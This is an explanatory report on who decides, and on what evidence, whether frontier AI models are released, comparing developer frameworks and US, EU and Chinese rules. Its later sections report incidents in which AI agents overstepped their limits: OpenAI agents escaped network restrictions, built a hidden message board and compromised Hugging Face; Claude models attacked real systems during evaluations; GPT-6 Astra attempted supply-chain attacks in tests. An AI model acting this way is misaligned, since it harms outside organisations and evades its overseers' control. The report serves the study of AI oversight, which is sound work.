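# Centralised and distributed governance of frontier AI model release

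## What is decided when a frontier model is released?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Releasing it means taking any step that gives more people or computer systems access to it, from letting the developer's own engineers use it to posting it online for anyone to download. The governance of release concerns who takes these steps, on what evidence, and who can prevent them.

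Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, wrote that a fairly small number of for-profit companies, mostly Western, had made most of these decisions until then, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private. Developers usually know their own systems best, but Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, pointed out that judging a system's wider effects takes knowledge from many disciplines, which a single organisation rarely has. People who accept that point still disagree about whether the developer should keep deciding with outside advice, a public authority should decide instead, or several independent bodies should share the task. A release also involves more than one decision, and each could go to a different body.

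### Release as a range of access

Developers had options between open and closed well before Solaiman's paper. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and researchers were already debating the many ways to release a system. Solaiman arranged these options along a gradient, sorting the generative AI systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, accessible through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, with the training data and code also public. The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can examine it and the less control the developer has over its use.

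Five levels of release cover most cases for frontier models. They include internal use as a separate level and leave out staging, which means moving from one level to the next over time. The last level concerns the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves.

| Level of access | What people can do with the model | Can the developer take it back? |
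|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and the company's own automated systems run it | Yes |
| Selected partners | Chosen outsiders test or use it | Yes, if the weights stay with the developer |
| Public interface | Anyone can type requests into a website or app | Yes |
| Programming access | Other firms' software sends it requests, and they build products on it | Yes, though those products may then stop working |
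| Published weights | Anyone can download it, run it and alter it | No |

Internal use belongs on the list because a model can do harm before any outsider has access to it. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how companies decide to do so (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that these systems may be able to modify code and launch training runs that change later systems, while most legal duties begin only at external release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026).

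As long as a model stays on servers that the developer controls, the developer can close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends that control because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses, nobody can recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write, points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. Poor security can have the same effect as a decision to publish. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to publish the weights afterwards, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

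Even a reversible release can be reversed only in part. Withdrawing a model prevents further use, but it cannot undo a break-in that somebody has already carried out with the model's help. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, suggest a middle way for some purposes, in which customers can fine-tune a model (train it further for their own needs) through an interface and the developer can still withdraw it.

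Ranking models from closed to open also doesn't show who can actually use them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published, took at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total, even when the model was compressed. A closed model with a chat page needs only a browser. Kembery and colleagues describe access in more detail by asking which parts of a model people get, what they may do with them, and which groups get them. For instance, a developer might let safety researchers inspect a model's inner workings while the public can only send it questions.

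### Three decisions inside one release

Whatever the level of access, somebody has to decide what the danger is, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. These decisions can follow a process used in older industries. In the risk-management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, an organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, estimates the risk, and compares the two. If the risk is too high, it adds protections and assesses the risk again.

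Problem definition means deciding which harms count, how to measure them and what level triggers action. The choice of safeguards covers the technical protections, access limits and timing used to address that problem. Risk acceptance is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that people may take the risk that remains after the safeguards.

Suppose a developer has trained a model, Ferret, that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's technicians could use Ferret to find and repair weak points in the hospital's systems, but a criminal gang could use it to find the same weak points and hold the hospital to ransom.

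Somebody first has to decide which attacks count as the problem. It might be only attacks on vital services such as hospitals and power grids, or it might include ransom attacks on small firms, which do less damage each but could be far more common. Somebody also has to choose a test. Suppose testers give Ferret 100 programs with known flaws and count how often it produces a working attack without human help. If 30 successes trigger extra protection and Ferret scores 41, extra protection is due. The figure of 30 is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or a halt are due. Most frontier developers rely on such thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, since it often leaves out context, such as who is likely to attack whom.

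The standard of comparison matters just as much. Ferret adds little danger compared with a rival's product that already scores 38, but it may add a great deal compared with a human expert working without AI. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using baselines as different as these, and they relay a warning that comparing each model with the previous one can let total risk climb unnoticed.

The next decision is how to address the problem. The developer, or whoever makes the decision, could train Ferret to refuse requests for working attacks, check customers' identities, watch accounts for suspicious patterns and keep the weights private. It could also run a trusted-access programme, giving Ferret to the maintainers of widely used software eight weeks before the public so that they can fix flaws before attackers get access. Safety standards rank protections inherent in a product above guards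 added afterwards, and guards above instructions, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. That ranking fits Ferret badly, because a version that had never learned how attacks work would be safer but much less useful to the hospital.

Now suppose that testers still get a working attack out of the protected Ferret in 2 of every 100 attempts. Whoever decides whether to accept this risk may have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Two people may accept all the evidence and still disagree about the release, because one gives more weight to the hospitals that will repair their systems in time and the other to those that will not. Bateman and colleagues call such decisions value judgements, which depend on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk and appetite for uncertainty. If the decision-maker rejects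 the risk, Ferret goes back for stronger safeguards, perhaps a longer head start or no public access.

In practice, these decisions can overlap. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. It limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. On this point, a manufacturer only has to show that its aircraft meets the limit, because the regulator has already accepted the remaining risk. A capability threshold cannot settle the question in the same way. Ferret's score of 41 is not an estimate of how many hospitals will be attacked, so somebody still has to judge the risk after the test. A developer can also accept a risk without noticing. If its policy is to release any model that scores under 30, it accepted the risk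 of all those models when it chose that threshold.

### Centralised and distributed, decision by decision

A decision is centralised when one body, whether a company or a state, makes it for everyone it covers. It is distributed when several partly independent bodies share it, each with its own information or power.

In a centralised system, one agency could define the problem by publishing a single list of harms and thresholds. In a distributed one, cyber-security agencies, public-health bodies and outside researchers could each contribute the dangers and tests they know best. Similarly, one body could prescribe all the safeguards, or several parties could each control the protection closest to them. Acceptance could require one signature, or the consent or votes of several bodies. A country could centralise some of these decisions and distribute others, as this possible arrangement for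 Ferret shows.

| Decision about Ferret | Who takes it | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count and what score triggers action | A national agency, for all developers | Centralised |
| Which protections, first users and timing | The developer sets the refusals, the cloud company that hosts Ferret watches the accounts, and software maintainers set the length of their head start | Distributed |
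| Whether people may run the remaining risk | The developer's chief executive | Centralised, in a different body |

The labels "centralised" and "distributed" also depend on whether one looks at a single company or the whole industry. If ten developers each decide alone about their own models, every decision is centralised within a company, but governance across the industry is fragmented because the companies share no decisions and have ten definitions of danger. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared fragmented and centralised governance among international institutions. They found that a central body has advantages in efficiency and political power but risks being slow and brittle.

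Polycentric governance is a distributed arrangement in which authorities overlap, monitor one another and can try different rules. The idea owes much to the Nobel laureate Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends that work to training data, model weights and pooled computing power. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the term to frontier AI as a whole, where laboratories, governments and investors each have a power that the others lack. The arrangement in the middle row of the table would not qualify as it stands, because the three parties divide the work on Ferret's safeguards but none checks the others' work.

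### Number, independence and the power to stop

Arguments about these arrangements often confuse the number of bodies that decide, their independence from the developer, and their power to stop a release. A company with four internal review committees has several bodies, but none is independent. An outside tester with its own budget may be fully independent but able only to publish a report. A licensing agency is a single body that is separate from the developer and can refuse permission for a release.

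Advice leaves the decision with the developer, who can read a warning about Ferret and still release the model, although a public warning may drive customers away. A veto gives its holder part of the decision, because the release cannot go ahead until the holder agrees. Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate this with a rocket launch, before which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. They think most laboratories, if honest, would have to say that outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They also regard a veto as only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

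Independence is a matter of degree. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who pays the evaluator and who can dismiss it. They recommend following NASA, which has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts' lives. An evaluator working inside the developer's offices might see everything and still fail this test of independence if the developer can end its contract.

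### Open weights and the number of projects

A single company can decide to release a model's weights, so open weights do not by themselves amount to distributed governance. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI explained the publication of Stable Diffusion as trust in the community, as opposed to "a centralized, unelected entity" controlling the technology, but the company itself made the decision to publish. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that publication spreads influence over later uses of a model, but that sharing control over AI also requires wider participation in high-impact decisions, including decisions about access. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes between democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance, and observes that these goals can conflict. If the public would rather restrict access to some systems, democratic governance may mean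 keeping them closed.

The subjects overlap when a model's weights are released. Once Ferret's weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor accounts or enforce refusals, and whoever runs a copy chooses its safeguards. Tse and colleagues describe this as a shift of oversight and mitigation from the developer to downstream users and firms. One company can therefore decide alone to distribute the choice of safeguards, and it cannot take that choice back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system that would allow open weights for models that can meet testable safety criteria and defer them for those that cannot. Someone would still have to write the criteria, and someone would have to judge whether Ferret meets them.

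Whether one project or several should build advanced AI is also a separate question. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and the number of builders does not determine who has the other two. For example, several governments could run a single joint laboratory and each hold a veto over its releases, or ten competing companies could all need permission from one agency.

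## Who can approve or stop a release today?

As of December 2026, developers make most decisions to release frontier models, usually through their senior executives. The US government may examine some models before release if the developer agrees. The European Commission can demand information and have a model taken off the market, but developers don't need its approval to release one. China requires services aimed at the public to pass a security assessment and enter an official register.

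An outside body may be able to require information about a model, advise on its release, delay or forbid the release, or withdraw the model afterwards. Few bodies have all of these powers.

### How developers assign the decision

A developer usually sets out its own procedure in a safety framework, which is a published policy covering dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they require and who decides. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

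Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company's experts assess the dangers of its models and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors.

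The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report themselves in one situation, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning that the model adds little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic had built Ferret, the hypothetical hacking model that scored 41, and defended its release mainly by pointing to a rival's model that scored 38, both bodies would have had to agree. However, the requirement applies to the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. The company promises to publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy does not say that the board or the trust must approve that analysis.

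Outside reviewers can publish criticism but cannot block a release. Anthropic must commission an external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one able to automate AI research, and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see an almost complete report and publish their comments, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait for those comments before it acts, although the company hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

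OpenAI separates advice from decisions more explicitly. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last published in full in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's announcement of this version, the group then assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that advice.

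The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, is above the leadership. OpenAI (2025) states in a progress report on its voluntary commitments that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. A delay without a time limit can amount to a veto. Delaware's attorney general described the power more strongly when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, stating that the committee could require measures including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would still count this power as a claim until the committee has used or tested it.

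OpenAI changed the documents and staffing behind its procedure during 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. iXBT's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company dissolved its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work on biological and cyber risks among other teams. The assessments continued, but no single team now specialised in the most severe scenarios.

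In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cyber-security. OpenAI was applying its threshold to a model while revising the document that contained it. A company may have good reasons to revise an old threshold at that moment, since it has just learned how the threshold works in practice. But it also has a commercial interest in how the threshold is revised, and no outside body has to approve the new wording.

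The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case and releases the model externally only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The company extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The February 2025 version listed three internal councils that might review the company's response, joined by "and/or", so it was unclear which would make the final decision on a given model.

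### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If a model crossed a capability threshold and the matching protections weren't ready, the company had to stop, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced that rule with commitments that depend on what competitors do.

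In its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both limited to models that meet the "highly capable" definition. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will also delay until it matches or exceeds their protection.

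These conditions leave a large gap. If Anthropic and one careless rival were about to develop equally powerful models, neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic would have no lead and not every competitor would be careful. The commitments also would not cover a model like Ferret, which is dangerous because it is skilled at hacking but cannot replace the company's researchers. Anthropic still promises to maintain specific protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it no longer promises to stop whenever its safeguards fall short of the requirements for a threshold.

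Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Finally, a single company might be unable to provide some of the protections planned for later thresholds, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND has called "currently not possible".

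Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses influence over safety research. Whether this justifies the change depends partly on what a pause is for. A pause may do little to lower the total risk if rivals soon release equivalent models, but it can still prevent the harm that the company's own model would do in the meantime. A commitment that holds regardless of competitors is also much easier for outsiders to check. Under the present version, they would also need to know how far ahead Anthropic believes it is.

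Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause for other reasons, and it later did so. On 30 November, eleven days after its stock market debut, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the early training of its next model by about six weeks, from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the training delay a precaution and said no specific safety risk had caused it. OpenAI had also paused two weeks of training intended for deployment during the summer, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the planned release of a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

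These pauses show that developers will sometimes accept costly delays, but each company chose to pause and can decide when the pause ends. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. In the United States, such delays have so far been mostly voluntary.

### How the frameworks scored

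*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the commitments in twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations and reasons for each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

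The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore came from developers not adopting one another's better practices.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
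| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

Governance had the widest gap, 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas some of the methods needed to analyse AI risk are still being developed. A company can appoint a risk officer or name the person with the final say without a scientific breakthrough. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25%, and the rest scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

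Most of the twelve frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. If a company promises not to accept "severe" risk but never defines the word, an outsider can't easily show that it has broken its promise.

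The scores measure written commitments, so a careless company with a detailed document could outscore a careful one with a vague document. The scoring also involved judgement, and the researchers checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They acknowledge that their benchmark is demanding, because other industries have had decades to develop these practices. The results also describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so its leading score doesn't apply to the current version.

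Some of these voluntary promises now have legal consequences. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to keep their promises, but may also encourage them to promise less.

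### The United States: early access by agreement

The main federal arrangement for advance testing comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers cyber-security but not other dangers, such as biological weapons. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August.

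The benchmark is meant to measure a model's skill at advanced cyber operations and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, makes this determination. The director must consult several others, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. The order doesn't name CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. The lead agencies only have to consult Commerce, through its standards institute.

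For models in the scheme, this partly centralises the definition of the problem. Anyone could have disputed Ferret's threshold of 30, but under the order, the test and its threshold can stay secret. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, and harder for outside researchers to find mistakes in it. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

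Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that receive it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, which may come well before public release. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

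Suppose Ferret's developer plans to give the model to software maintainers on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 26 April. If the developer joins the scheme and grants the full period, officials can start testing on 30 January, 30 days before the maintainers get access and 86 days before the public does. If they find a serious problem, they can warn the developer, suggest safeguards or recommend different partners. The order gives them no power to change either release date. The 30 days is also a maximum, so the developer could offer them only a week.

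The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This clause prevents agencies from using that section to require licences, but Congress could still require them by law, and another part of the order preserves any authority agencies already have under existing statutes. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital harmed by an untested model could not sue under it.

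Developers may still have reasons to take part. Government testers know about attack methods and vulnerable systems that a company may not, and a developer gains politically from cooperating. The order also directs officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks, get cyber-security tools and, where appropriate, covered models. A separate clearinghouse is to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. These arrangements could matter more than the testing for a model like Ferret, because they could help defenders use the weeks before public release.

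The agencies completed the framework in August but have not published it, so outsiders know its design from the order but not the detailed terms, such as what happens when testers and a developer disagree. Federal officials have also intervened in some releases, and several leading companies have signed a voluntary accord with the president. Bills pending in Congress could change the government's role. In November, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. Under his proposal, developers could no longer decline testing.

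### The European Union: enforcement without prior approval

The EU has binding rules for general-purpose models but does not require developers to get a licence for them. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

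The Commission can first request documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. If these aren't enough to tell whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

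The Act calls these steps requests, but Article 101 allows fines for offences that include withholding information, refusing access and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Developers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

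None of this requires the Commission to approve a model before release. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signatories also report on the safety of each covered model around the time it reaches the market. The Commission may therefore know a good deal about a model before the public can use it, and could raise objections with the developer, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a response before releasing the model.

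If Ferret went on sale in Europe and hospitals then came under attack, the Commission could ask for the developer's test results, run its own evaluation and have the model restricted. That might take weeks or months. The restriction would apply to the EU market, so a gang elsewhere might keep its access. Even so, the prospect of a large fine may influence the developer before release, when this kind of enforcement can do the most good.

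### China: filing before a public service opens

China's system is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in 2023. They took effect on 15 August that year. Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to include general chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities.

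The text doesn't describe a licence, but in practice filing is close to prior approval, because officials can withhold the filing number that a provider needs before a public launch. Chatbot providers apply through a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, and officials review the documents and test the service. A company that builds a product on somebody else's filed model can usually follow a simpler registration procedure.

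A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what the security assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, so a model could meet this precise, public threshold while being very good at finding flaws in software, the kind of ability that worries people about frontier models.

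The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese company could therefore run a powerful model internally without going through this procedure. After launch, officials can inspect a service and require its provider to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works. They can order corrections and, in serious cases or if the provider refuses, suspend the service.

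### The formal powers compared

The table lists each body's powers under the frameworks and rules described above. It leaves out a board's general authority to replace executives, and informal influence such as a warning from an official whom a company doesn't want to offend. "Withdraw" means ending access to a model that people are already using, which no body can fully do once the weights are public.

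| Body | Require information | Advise | Delay | Forbid | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | They decide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | They receive the Risk Reports; the trust can request an external review | Yes | Only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Not specified |
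| Anthropic's external reviewers | They receive the report but cannot compel more | Yes, in public | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's leadership | Yes | It decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | It reviews the internal reports | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, as part of its oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Delaware's attorney general | Not specified |
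| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | They review the safety case | Yes | Yes, for models at a critical capability level | Yes, for models at a critical capability level | Not specified |
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Only if the developer agrees | Yes | No | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | No prior approval | It can restrict a model on the EU market | Yes, within the EU |
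| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Yes | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services | Yes, by suspending the service |

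## Who has the knowledge a release decision needs?

Advocates of sharing release decisions usually start by claiming that no developer knows enough to take them alone. A release decision requires at least four kinds of knowledge: how the model works and behaves, what each hazard involves, how strong the defences are, and what matters to the people affected. The table applies these to Ferret, the hypothetical hacking model.

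| Kind of knowledge | What somebody would need to know about Ferret | Who mostly holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How training produced its hacking skill, and whether it ever attacks systems that nobody asked it to attack | The developer |
| The hazard | How criminal gangs choose victims, and which steps of an attack still need a human expert | Security firms, police and intelligence agencies |
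| The defences | How many hospitals run a flawed program, and how long each needs to repair it | Hospital technicians, software maintainers and suppliers |
| What affected people value | Whether they would accept some extra attacks now in return for safer hospitals later | Patients, hospital staff and the wider public |

Whether an eight-week head start for defenders is long enough depends on how long hospitals take to install repairs, and Ferret's developer may have no idea how long that is. Leaving the decision with the developer may still make sense, because it might be able to hire experts or buy the information it lacks, and outsiders might know even less.

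### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

Developers' clearest advantage over outsiders should be knowing what their own models are doing. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, after employees had noticed several warning signs.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the events back to May, when agents in training were working on tasks that needed files they could not reach. They began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that OpenAI had provided only for distributing software packages, and these notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

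On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cyber-security evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The service crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and began repairs. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

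Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents built a new message board the following day and regained access to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems while looking for material to help them complete their tests. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later, about eight weeks after its team had first noticed the agents' behaviour. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

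The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, described the same lapse in a brief published on 21 September. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

This was mainly a failure to combine what the company already knew. One team had seen the message board in May, and other employees had linked it to an evaluation in June, but the people with the authority to respond did not have all the information. An outside body without access to OpenAI's network would have known even less. OpenAI's remedy is to centralise its incident response, which may well be sensible for this kind of problem.

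Yet Hugging Face, an outsider, also had information that OpenAI lacked. It had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At that point, OpenAI had records of the models responsible but had not yet noticed the attack in them.

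### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cyber-security evaluations in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The instructions for these evaluations described Claude as being in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic said in its first account that neither it nor the outside company that built the evaluations had known about the error until the July search, although a closer review of transcripts or network logs could have revealed it.

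The search also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

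Anthropic therefore held the evidence of the January incident for about seven months before finding it. The company found it because it had to prepare the files for METR, which had not yet examined them. Outside review can help in this way even when the reviewer knows much less about the model than the developer does.

In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their targets were simulated. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss strong evidence that the targets were real, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements. Its audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and it had never tested the models on a cyber-security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted bounds.

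### What UK AISI's tests added about Astra

An outside tester can also contribute by choosing different tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, includes the institute's main findings.

UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so it could not reach any real system. The researchers wanted to see whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise. In some runs, it tried to get harmful code accepted into a simulated open-source project. This is a kind of supply-chain attack, because anyone who later installed the project's software would also receive the harmful code.

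| What the instructions said about the internet | Runs with this behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whether it was in or out of bounds | 60 of 499 | 12% |
| More explicitly out of bounds | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |

OpenAI had run a much larger simulation using its employees' coding tasks. Across 54,218 tasks, its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. These figures suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol, but UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because ordinary coding tasks would rarely show what a model does when given a hard hacking problem with unclear limits.

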